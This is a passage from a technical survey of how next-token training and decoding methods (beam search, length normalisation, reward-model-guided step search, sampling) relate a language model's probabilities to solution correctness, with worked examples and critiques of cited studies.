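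Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different estimator avoids this growth. It takes the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to a whole demonstration and passes it through a function that stays between −1 and 1. This prevents one long demonstration from outweighing hundreds of others, and $C$ becomes a constant. This estimator would choose A, but it has to test each candidate against its strongest rival, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical compared with ordinary training.

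Here, token-level and whole-sequence training differ because the bounded function does not split into a sum over tokens as the logarithm does. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses can multiply the best model's error by a factor proportional to length. They acknowledge that the best model's error in their example is only $2^{-T}$, which is still tiny when multiplied by $T$. Their result for ordinary likelihood training does not depend on such a small error. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring $C$ close to a constant, even for a simplified class of next-token models. This does not rule out an algorithm for which $C$ grows with the square root of the length.

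### Low loss and poor coverage

A model can also have a low average loss and still give some good solutions almost no chance of appearing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p^*}\left[\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{\hat p(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of reference solutions whose probability under the model is at most $1/N$ of what it should be, where $N$ is the number of solutions one can sample. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If a verifier picks out a correct solution whenever the sample contains one, the success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a high pass@N.

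Cross-entropy, the expected training loss, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution plus a constant that is the same for every model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio above, while coverage depends on how often that ratio is extreme. The following example uses two invented models and problems that each have one correct solution.

| Probability of the correct solution | Divergence | pass@1 | pass@32 |
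|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 on every problem | 2.08 | 12.5% | 98.6% |
| 1 on 90% of problems, $e^{-15}$ on the rest | 1.50 | 90% | 90% |

The second model has the lower loss and is much better with a single sample. With 32 samples the first model overtakes it, because the second has practically no chance on a tenth of the problems.

A low divergence limits how bad coverage can be, through $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le D/\ln(N/e)$, but the limit is weak for long solutions. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, so guaranteeing that at most 10% of the reference solutions are out of reach would require an $N$ of about $10^{44}$. Chen and colleagues prove a better bound for maximum likelihood training that has no explicit dependence on length. The two bounds differ largely because of rare events. If one solution in 10,000 uses an unusual method, 1,000 demonstrations will probably not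 include it. A model that gives the method zero probability has infinite divergence, even though it misses only 0.01% of the solutions.

The better bound again assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and it applies to the model that exactly maximizes the likelihood. For a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues show that one pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can make coverage depend on length again, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

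In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage was the better predictor of pass@N. On longer problems the final divergence grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not change. Good coverage still only makes it likely that a correct solution is somewhere in the sample. Without a verifier, the decoder has to find it by other means. (Some losses target pass@N directly, as a later section explains.)

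### A rule that teacher forcing can fail to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan regard snowballing as a problem of generation, because the account starts from a model that usually predicts the next token correctly. They argue that teacher forcing can fail to produce such a model. They test this with a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, where several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. For example, if the graph has the paths 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8, the start is 7 and the goal is 8, the model has to write 7→5→1→8.

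| Correct text so far | Next node | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from the goal: 8, 1, 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Look up the only edge that leaves 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Look up the only edge that leaves 1 |

In teacher forcing, the model receives the correct node 5 when it learns to predict 1. It can therefore learn the last two predictions as a lookup that ignores the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the lookup works, only the choice of 5 still produces a loss. To choose 5 correctly, the model has to chain several backward steps, and one wrong step leads to an arbitrary node. Almost-correct rules therefore don't lower the loss in a way that could guide training. Under simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that finding the correct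 rule takes time exponential in the length of the path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two Transformers, one of them pretrained, and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs each. All had perfect accuracy on the training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, their accuracy was about $1/d$, the same as picking the first step at random. Given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal. Training on the reversed path, which starts at the goal and needs only lookups, greatly improved accuracy, even for models without pretraining. The networks can therefore represent and learn the backward rule.

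The failure is consistent with the equivalence Blondel and colleagues proved, which concerns exact probabilities for every graph. With a finite training set, a model can also memorise the first steps, as apparently happened here.

This failure does not occur on every graph. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Looking beyond the next token* that a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved two of the smaller graph types perfectly with ordinary next-token training. It did no better than chance on graphs with 20 paths or with two longer paths.

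### Training on future tokens

Thankaraj and colleagues change the training data but not the architecture or the basic loss. In half of the training examples, they copy a later part of the solution to an earlier position and enclose it in two marker tokens. The example above might become 7, [1], 5, 1, 8, where the brackets stand for the markers. The model now has to predict 1 before 5 appears, so the lookup no longer works. At test time, the model can generate the path as usual or start with such a subgoal. The table gives the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model when the copied part varies at random.

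| Training and generation | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 20 paths, length 5 | 2 paths, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Future tokens in training, ordinary generation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Future tokens in training, subgoal first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The method also helped the model trace an algorithm that finds a graph's strongly connected components, a task with no single decisive step. On the largest graphs, which had 15 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% with ordinary generation and to 51% when the model wrote a subgoal first.

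In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have the model look ahead without outputting any tokens. Before choosing a token, the model feeds its internal state back in as input several times. It is trained to predict the demonstration's next token from the first of these states, the token after that from the second, and so on. The states can also influence one another, so a conflict several steps ahead can change the choice of the next token. Noci and colleagues compared this latent lookahead with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which give the model extra computation but don't train it to predict tokens beyond the next one. All the models in the table were two-layer networks without pretraining.

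| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (which of two nodes a root leads to) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The Sudoku gains are unlikely to come from extra computation alone, since an ordinary 32-layer network reached only 80% on the small puzzles. The maze result is weak because the gain over ordinary training was only six mazes out of 200 in the test set.

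The benefit mostly disappeared in pretrained language models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's best score was 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. A half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's best score was 47.0%, compared with 46.3%. Each fine-tuned model came from a single training run, so these differences may be noise. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already teach some lookahead. So far, these methods have fixed a failure in specially built tasks, but there is little evidence that they improve the mathematical reasoning of existing models.

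### What more demonstrations would cure

| Failure | Would more demonstrations cure it? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate probabilities, although the class contains the true distribution | Yes. Four times as many halve the bound on the lost success rate. | A smaller class that still contains it |
| Poor recovery after an error | Only indirectly, by making errors rarer | Demonstrations that include corrections |
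| Growth of error with length when no model in the class fits | No | A richer class or a different loss |
| Good solutions missing from the model's samples | Yes, if the new demonstrations contain them | Better selection of training checkpoints |
| The shortcut on star graphs | Probably not in the same format | Reversed paths, future tokens, or a larger pretrained model |

The conclusion about star graphs depends on Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that the shortcut fits any number of examples, but their experiments always used 200,000.

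Sometimes more data would work in principle, but the amount needed is impractically large. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to decide whether a string of 50 bits has odd or even parity. A quarter of the demonstrations wrote out the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned the long method quickly but could not learn to give the answer in one step, so its short answers were guesses. Sampling was therefore correct about 62.5% of the time, because the 25% of samples with long solutions were right and so were half of the remaining 75%. Greedy decoding stayed at 50% accuracy, even after more than ten million training sequences.

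The model's probabilities explain the difference. Each of the two short guesses has a probability of 37.5%, while the correct long solution has 25%. After the first token, stopping is therefore more likely than continuing, so greedy decoding stops. A perfect search for the most probable sequence would also return a guess. Both methods return the long solution only if its share $q$ exceeds $(1-q)/2$, which requires $q > 1/3$, and the experiments showed a threshold near that value. Tsilivis and colleagues repaired the model with reinforcement learning, which needs a verifier. But when three quarters of the demonstrations were long, greedy decoding solved the task after next-token training alone.

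## Decoding experiments: searching for more probable solutions

A better search helps only if a model's more probable solutions are also better ones. The first large tests of this were in machine translation, where beam search was the standard decoder, so a wider beam looked like a safe way to use more computation.

### Wider beams in machine translation

In older statistical translation systems, widening the beam typically produced translations with higher model scores and better quality, though the gains shrank as the beam grew. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width of neural models for eight language pairs. Wider beams still found translations with higher model scores, but in almost all cases quality peaked and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because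 wider beams produced shorter translations.

*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name. Developers kept the beam narrow, and most production systems still use widths of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

When the quality of beam search output falls, the cause may be search errors, model errors or both. Exact search can separate them because it always finds the output the model scores highest. Any bad result it returns is therefore a model error, and beam search has made a search error whenever its output scores lower than that result. Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search practical by running beam search first and using its score as the initial cut-off. Their program then explored one continuation at a time and tried the end marker before any other token, which often raised the cut-off early.

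For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty. Ruling out the empty translation helped only slightly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring ones were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

They also ran exact search with the translation length fixed exactly, on the 48.3% of test sentences for which this slower search was practical. Exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, when the length matched the beam search output, and 37.9 when it matched the human reference. Search errors therefore did little harm among translations of equal length, and most of the damage came from comparing translations of different lengths.

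### When the most probable text is unrepresentative

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that such results reflect the decoder more than the model. The mode is only one of a vast number of possible texts, so it may have very little of the total probability. To measure this, they drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for six translation directions. On held-out sentences from the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability, depending on the direction. On separate test sets for Nepali and Sinhala, languages with little training data, they covered less than 1%.

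The empty translation was rare in these samples. On the test sets, it appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of the sentences, depending on the translation direction. For sentences where it did appear, Eikema and Aziz found it only about 1.2 times in 1,000 draws. So the most probable text can have a probability of only about one in a thousand. The samples also matched the lengths of the reference translations fairly well, while beam search outputs were usually too short.

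This evidence supports the model's distribution, but a single random sample can still be a poor translation. On METEOR, another measure of agreement with a reference, single samples scored up to 14.4 points below beam search. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws several samples and returns the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so this method cannot select it. With 30 samples, the method scored higher than beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets (26.0 versus 24.3) but lower on the German ones (34.4 versus 37.1).

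If two worked solutions count as similar only when they have the same final answer, the same rule becomes self-consistency, which samples several solutions and returns the most common answer. In the four-sequence example, self-consistency would tend to choose the answer that ba and bb share, although ab is the most probable sequence.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a model with perfect probabilities can have a useless mode, or most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples instead contain one of ten bad texts. Each good abstract has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad text has probability $\varepsilon/10$, so the bad texts are more probable when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the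 most probable text is bad, although a random sample is almost always good.

The problem also occurs in large language models. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. This response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with the original model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Fine-tuning on full responses evidently reduced the problem but did not remove it. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output". When the original LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with only one correct answer.

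Searching for probable texts can also be the right approach. In another of their examples, the training texts are good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A sampled story contains ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. But the most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word.

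Worked solutions can contain both kinds of fault. Arithmetic slips resemble the spelling errors if they take many different forms, because each slip is improbable and a search for the most probable solution avoids it. A stock shortcut or common misconception resembles the ten bad texts. It takes nearly the same form every time, so its probability is concentrated, while the probability of correct solutions is spread over many wordings. Whether more search helps depends on which kind of fault is more common among the highest-ranked solutions.

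### Length bias and what normalisation does to it

Because the sequence score falls with every token, a long solution's tokens must be more predictable on average than a short one's to reach the same score. The following numbers are invented. The short wrong solution skips the difficult part of a problem, and the padded one adds 300 highly predictable tokens of repetition to it.

| Solution | Tokens | Average log-probability per token | Sequence score |
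|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.15 | −30 |
| Correct | 400 | −0.10 | −40 |
| Wrong, padded | 500 | −0.072 | −36 |

The short wrong solution has a sequence score 10 higher than the correct one, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable. Its tokens are less predictable on average, but it has only half as many. The length-normalised score, which divides by the number of tokens, reverses the order, with −0.10 for the correct solution and −0.15 for the wrong one. Dividing by a power of the length also reverses the order if the exponent is above about 0.42.

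Normalisation removes the automatic advantage of stopping early, but it rewards adding predictable text. The 300 repeated tokens lower the probability of the wrong solution but raise its average to −0.072, which puts it ahead of the correct one. No choice of power ranks the correct solution first among all three. Averaging also doesn't help with bad texts of normal length, such as those Yoshida and colleagues describe from a translation model that sometimes copies its input.

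Another drawback is that the averaged score is no longer a probability. Unlike the sequence score, an average can rise as tokens are added. Exact search therefore needs a separate cut-off for each length, and beam search can stop too soon because a longer candidate might still score higher than the best complete one. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* reports that a better stopping rule alone improved length normalisation by 0.9 BLEU.

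Stahlberg and Byrne compared the two scores on the same 48.3% of their test sentences. The length ratio is the output length divided by the reference length.

| Search | BLEU, sequence score | Length ratio | BLEU, normalised score | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Beam search, width 30 | 36.7 | 0.98 | 36.3 | 1.04 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 | 36.4 | 1.03 |

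Length normalisation prevents the collapse under exact search, but removing every search error then gains only 0.1 BLEU, and the result still scores below plain beam search with a width of 10. The exact search also covered only a limited range of lengths, which may have hidden a preference for overlong outputs. Koehn and Knowles found that normalisation improved the best achievable quality for five of their eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, though quality still fell at larger widths.

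### Beam search over reasoning steps

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested whether a model's own probabilities can guide a search through worked solutions. Their beam search extends solutions by a whole reasoning step, about a paragraph, rather than by a single token. With a width of $k$, the decoder samples $k$ possible next steps for each of its $k$ partial solutions, scores all $k^2$ candidates, and keeps the best $k$. With a width of 1, it samples one step after another without choosing between candidates.

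The score was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Ranking by low perplexity is the same as ranking by the length-normalised score, except that here the average included the prompt as well as the solution. For comparison, Dalal and colleagues repeated the search with a process reward model trained on mathematics problems, which scored each new step by the estimated probability that it was correct.

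They ran both searches on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All runs used a temperature of 0.7 and at most 24 steps, with three random seeds per setting. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
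|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity, a width of 4 left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points with the same models and the same search procedure. The absence of any benefit from perplexity is clearer than the harm. At width 4, the standard error was 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so neither drop is large compared with its uncertainty. (A much larger fall under beam search, from 54.6% to 8.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, belongs with the experiments on changing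 the training loss, and the next section covers a 2026 correlation study that also used beam search.)

Including the prompt in the average may have distorted the ranking. For example, suppose a prompt of 200 tokens has an average log-probability of −2. A continuation of 100 tokens at −0.10 brings the overall average to −1.37, while a continuation of 200 tokens at −0.20 brings it to −1.10. The longer continuation ranks higher, although its own tokens are less predictable, because it reduces the prompt's share of the average. Prompts are usually harder to predict than a model's own output, so this score could favour long steps. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against perplexity computed in this way, but weaker evidence against likelihood-based scores in general.

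Dalal and colleagues also looked at individual failures in Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions. In one case, a path to the wrong answer scored 0.009 higher than a path to the right one. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart. They also examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4, and found that the wrong path consistently had the better score. That is weak evidence of a bias towards wrong paths, because a search that maximises the score will usually find better-scoring paths whether they are right or wrong. A fair test would also include the questions on which the wider search corrected an error.

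### The extreme-value account

Dalal and colleagues explain the results with the statistics of maxima. They treat each candidate's score as its true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, drawn independently for each candidate. One of the $n$ candidates is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the $n-1$ wrong ones by $D$.

The chance that Gaussian noise exceeds $t$ standard deviations shrinks roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $n-1$ wrong candidates, the largest error therefore lies near the $t$ for which $(n-1)\,e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. The best-scoring wrong candidate gains about $s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ simply from being the luckiest of many. The correct candidate has only one draw and gains nothing on average. The two expected scores are equal when

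$$D = s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Dalal and colleagues take this $n$ as the largest useful number of candidates. Since their search scores $k^2$ candidates per step, the largest useful width $k$ is the square root of $n$, rounded down. The last column below is not in their paper but follows from their assumptions. It gives the probability that the correct candidate scores highest in a pool of 16, where a random pick would be right 6% of the time.

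| $D/s$ | $n$ | Largest useful width | Correct candidate ranks first among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 1.13 ≈ 2 | 1 | 14% |
| 2.33 | 1 + 15.1 ≈ 16 | 4 | 70% |

Choosing the highest score beats choosing at random for any pool size. All candidates have the same noise and the correct one has a higher average, so it is always the most likely to come first. Even with a ratio of 0.5 and far more candidates than the formula allows, choosing the highest score finds the correct candidate more than twice as often as choosing at random. The formula gives the pool size at which the expected score of the best wrong candidate reaches that of the correct one. Under these assumptions search is still better than no search beyond that size, so the formula cannot explain why Llama and Mistral lost accuracy.

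The formula is also inaccurate for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, the square-root expression puts the largest error at 2.33 standard deviations, while the paper's more precise expression gives about 1.77. Using the more precise value would allow a much larger pool at the same ratio.

The assumption of one correct candidate matters even more. Dalal and colleagues describe it as the hardest case, and it does make their estimate cautious, but it also means that every additional candidate is wrong. In a real search, each new sample has some chance of being correct, so a larger pool contains more correct candidates too, and random errors can also raise their scores. If correct and wrong candidates have the same Gaussian noise, a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. The best score in a pool rises with its size, so a wider search always helps under these conditions.

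Search does harm only if most of the highest-scoring candidates are wrong. This can happen even when correct candidates score higher on average, if the scores of wrong candidates vary more. Suppose that half of all candidates are correct and that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. A candidate that scores 1 then has a 69% chance of being correct, but one that scores 4 has only a 14% chance. Scores that high are rare in a small pool of candidates but usually appear in a large one. When the score is likelihood, repetitive text and stock wrong answers could get the highest scores in this way, like the bad abstracts in Yoshida and colleagues' example.

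It is also doubtful that the scorer's errors are independent. Dalal and colleagues argue that they are, because each candidate is sampled and scored separately. But candidates that continue the same partial solution share most of their text, so an error in judging that text affects them all, and one overrated beginning can fill the whole beam. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, use the same Gaussian assumption for process reward models. They say that they chose it to keep the mathematics tractable and that systematic errors may be correlated across similar partial solutions.

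Dalal and colleagues did not measure $D$ or $s$, which they acknowledge are not directly observable. They inferred that the ratio is low for perplexity because it did not help, and perhaps 2.33 or more for the process reward model because it helped up to width 4. Any ratio below about 1.48 gives a largest useful width of 1, so the flat results for Qwen fit a wide range of values. The experiment is therefore consistent with the formula but does not test it. Testing it would require estimating the ratio from labelled solutions first and then predicting the best width. Dalal and colleagues suggest making this estimate but did not make it.

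Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems with known answers. This takes little compute and shows whether a score can support a wider search.

### What newer beam searches use as a score

Most of the 2026 work on searching through reasoning steps does not rank partial solutions by likelihood alone. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) both use trained evaluators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that adds a learned estimate of correctness to the sequence score.

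*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo et al., 2026) comes closer to using the model's own signals. Its method, Gambit, runs 256 solutions in parallel and scores each one with a small network that reads the language model's internal states at the end of every reasoning step. At regular intervals, it drops the 16 lowest-scoring solutions and starts new branches from 16 of the highest-scoring ones. A solution must contain at least 12,000 tokens before it can branch, because early scores are too noisy. Gambit chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by each solution's score.

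On problems from the 2024 HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, Gambit raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 65.0%, from 50.8% with self-consistency. Much of this gain came from the scorer, since STEP, an earlier method that uses the same scorer but only removes weak solutions, reached 61.7%. Across three models and five benchmarks, Gambit's advantage over STEP ranged from 0 to 3.3 points.

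Gambit avoids the problems of likelihood by replacing it with a scorer that Yang and colleagues trained on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct. This scorer is a small reward model, and a noisy trained score can still mislead the search. In one example, the correct answer was 204, but the highest-scoring of the first branches ended in 203 and scored 0.610. A later branch from it added the missing 1 and scored only slightly higher, at 0.632. The vote chose 204 by a total of 24.02 to 21.81, so the result did not depend on the small difference between those two scores.

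Trained scorers also differ greatly in how much search they can support. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the decoder kept four partial solutions and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. A process reward model trained on pseudo-labels did much worse than the best one, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. Joo and Klabjan address this weakness by keeping high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another, so that one overrated idea cannot fill the whole set. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary search with the same reward models.

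*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks partial solutions by likelihood. The decoder cannot read the model's probabilities, so it must estimate them by sampling each next token many times. Rare tokens that appear in the sample can displace the correct solution from the beam, and discarding tokens with low estimated probability greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The main version of the method uses a reward model to choose among the finished solutions, but another returns the one with the highest estimated likelihood.

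Their guarantees rest on a strong condition. At every depth $t$, the beginning of the correct solution must have an average log-probability at least $\kappa > 0$ higher than any other beginning of the same length. He and colleagues show that without this condition, width-1 beam search can discard the correct solution with probability at least 75%, however many samples it draws. Their main experiments use a simulated language model, so they do not show how often real models satisfy the condition.

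The condition also removes most of the need for a search. If a rival matches the correct solution until token $t$, only the probabilities of their $t$-th tokens differ up to that point, so the correct token must be at least $e^{t\kappa}$ times as probable as the alternative. With $\kappa = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 22,000 at the hundredth token. The correct token is therefore the most probable one at every step, and a decoder that can read the probabilities would find the whole solution by greedy decoding.

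## Correlation studies: are more probable solutions more often correct?

To test directly whether more probable solutions are more often correct, researchers sample solutions, mark each one right or wrong, and correlate correctness with sequence score. The result depends on which solutions they compare. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured the correlation at four levels and found that a strong correlation at one level did not imply a strong one at the others.

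### Four levels of comparison

Zenn and Geiping tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, OLMo 3 with 7 billion, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, which they list at 8 billion. They used base models and post-trained models, which were trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), medical exam questions (MedQA), three subjects from the knowledge test MMLU, and following instructions about the form of a text (IFEval), with at most 500 prompts each.

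Four of the eight decoding methods change one next-token distribution at a time: low-temperature sampling and three methods that discard unlikely tokens before drawing (top-k, top-p and ε-sampling). Beam search and best-of-N aim for the most probable sequence. Best-of-N draws N solutions and returns the one with the highest sequence score. The other two methods draw approximately from the power distribution. They need so much computation that Zenn and Geiping capped all outputs at 3,072 tokens and switched off the long "thinking" mode of the post-trained Qwen3 models.

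| Level | What varies | Relation between probability and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Across problems | The problem and its solution | Mostly positive, strongest on MATH500 |
| Across settings | One setting of a method, such as the temperature | Positive and negative about equally often |
| Across methods | The decoding method | No consistent direction |
| Within a prompt | The sampled solution to one problem | Centred on zero, except on MATH500 |

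### Across problems

Zenn and Geiping sorted the solutions to a whole dataset by sequence score, divided them into ten equal groups, and correlated the groups' average scores with their accuracy. For the Qwen3-8B base model with one of the power samplers, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. Apart from beam search, the choice of decoding method made little difference. Base models always had negative correlations on IFEval, while post-trained models had mostly positive ones on every dataset. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few examples of instruction following, or may fail to distinguish likely texts in general from those that break a formatting instruction.

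A correlation over groups measures how closely the groups follow a straight line, however shallow its slope. If ten groups have evenly spaced scores and accuracy rises evenly from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation over the groups is 1, but over individual solutions it is only about 0.06. Zenn and Geiping also calculated a rank correlation from individual solutions, which showed the same pattern with less extreme values. The positive relation is therefore real, but the near-perfect group correlation exaggerates how well the score predicts whether a single solution is correct.

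The correlation across problems was stronger where the model was more accurate. Across all datasets, methods and models, the relationship between accuracy and this correlation had r = 0.66 for base models and r = 0.59 for post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping conclude that a model may need to be fairly good at a task before it can improve by learning from its own probable solutions. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the points cluster by dataset and there are only six datasets.

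### Changing the settings or the method

For each method, Zenn and Geiping compared the two most extreme settings, such as temperatures of 0.25 and 0.7. The setting that gave more probable solutions was also more accurate in only about half of the cases, and no method showed a consistent benefit across models and datasets. This analysis counts only the direction of each change. Many of the changes may be due to chance, because an accuracy near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The even split could mean that the settings help on some tasks and hurt on others, or that they often make little difference.

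The comparison used sampling at a temperature of 0.25 as the baseline and gave every other method its most accurate setting on the test problems. Even with this advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline on all datasets. The power samplers reliably found more probable solutions, but these were not always more accurate. Methods that change one token at a time often produced less probable but more accurate solutions.

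Beam search usually returned less probable solutions than the baseline, and often less accurate ones. The lower probabilities are possible because the software Zenn and Geiping used divides scores by length, so the search did not optimize for the highest sequence score, and its outputs were unusually long. When they repeated the comparison with the average log-probability per token, many individual results changed direction, but there was still no consistent pattern.

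### Repeated answers to one prompt

The finest-grained comparison calculated a rank correlation within each set of 32 solutions, all sampled from the same prompt at a temperature of 0.25. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a clearly positive average. Much of the spread may be noise, since chance alone produces correlations of around ±0.18 with 32 solutions, but noise cannot explain the higher average on MATH500.

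Prompts that the model answered correctly more often tended to have more positive correlations between score and correctness, though with large variation. This would happen if a high score mainly showed that a solution was close to the answer the model gives most often. Scores would then be higher for correct solutions when that answer is right, and for incorrect solutions otherwise. Zenn and Geiping did not test this explanation.

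The weak correlation within prompts also fits their voting results with the Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU. Ordinary self-consistency, which gives each solution one vote, generally beat weighting the votes by the solutions' probabilities. Voting over power samples instead mostly raised accuracy on MATH500 but mostly lowered it on GPQA and MMLU. With power samples, weighting the votes made no consistent difference.

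### Why a strong correlation can be useless for selection

In a constructed example, a model generates many solutions to an easy problem and a hard one. For each problem, half the solutions have the higher of two scores and half have the lower.

| Problem | Sequence score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −20 | 90% |
| Easy | −22 | 90% |
| Hard | −60 | 20% |
| Hard | −62 | 20% |

Over all solutions, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.70. Yet choosing the most probable solution to each problem gives an average accuracy of 55%, the same as choosing at random. The correlation would hardly change if the more probable solutions were correct less often than the less probable ones, at 85% versus 95% on the easy problem and 15% versus 25% on the hard one. Choosing by probability would then lower average accuracy to 50%.

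Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a similar example to show that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. The law of total covariance separates the two effects. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let $x$ be the problem:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, \log p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c, \log p \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within problems}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[\log p \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between problems}}.$$

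In the table, the first term is 0 and the second is 7. A decoder can use only the first, because it has to answer the problem it is given. The second is still useful for other decisions, such as which answers a person should check.

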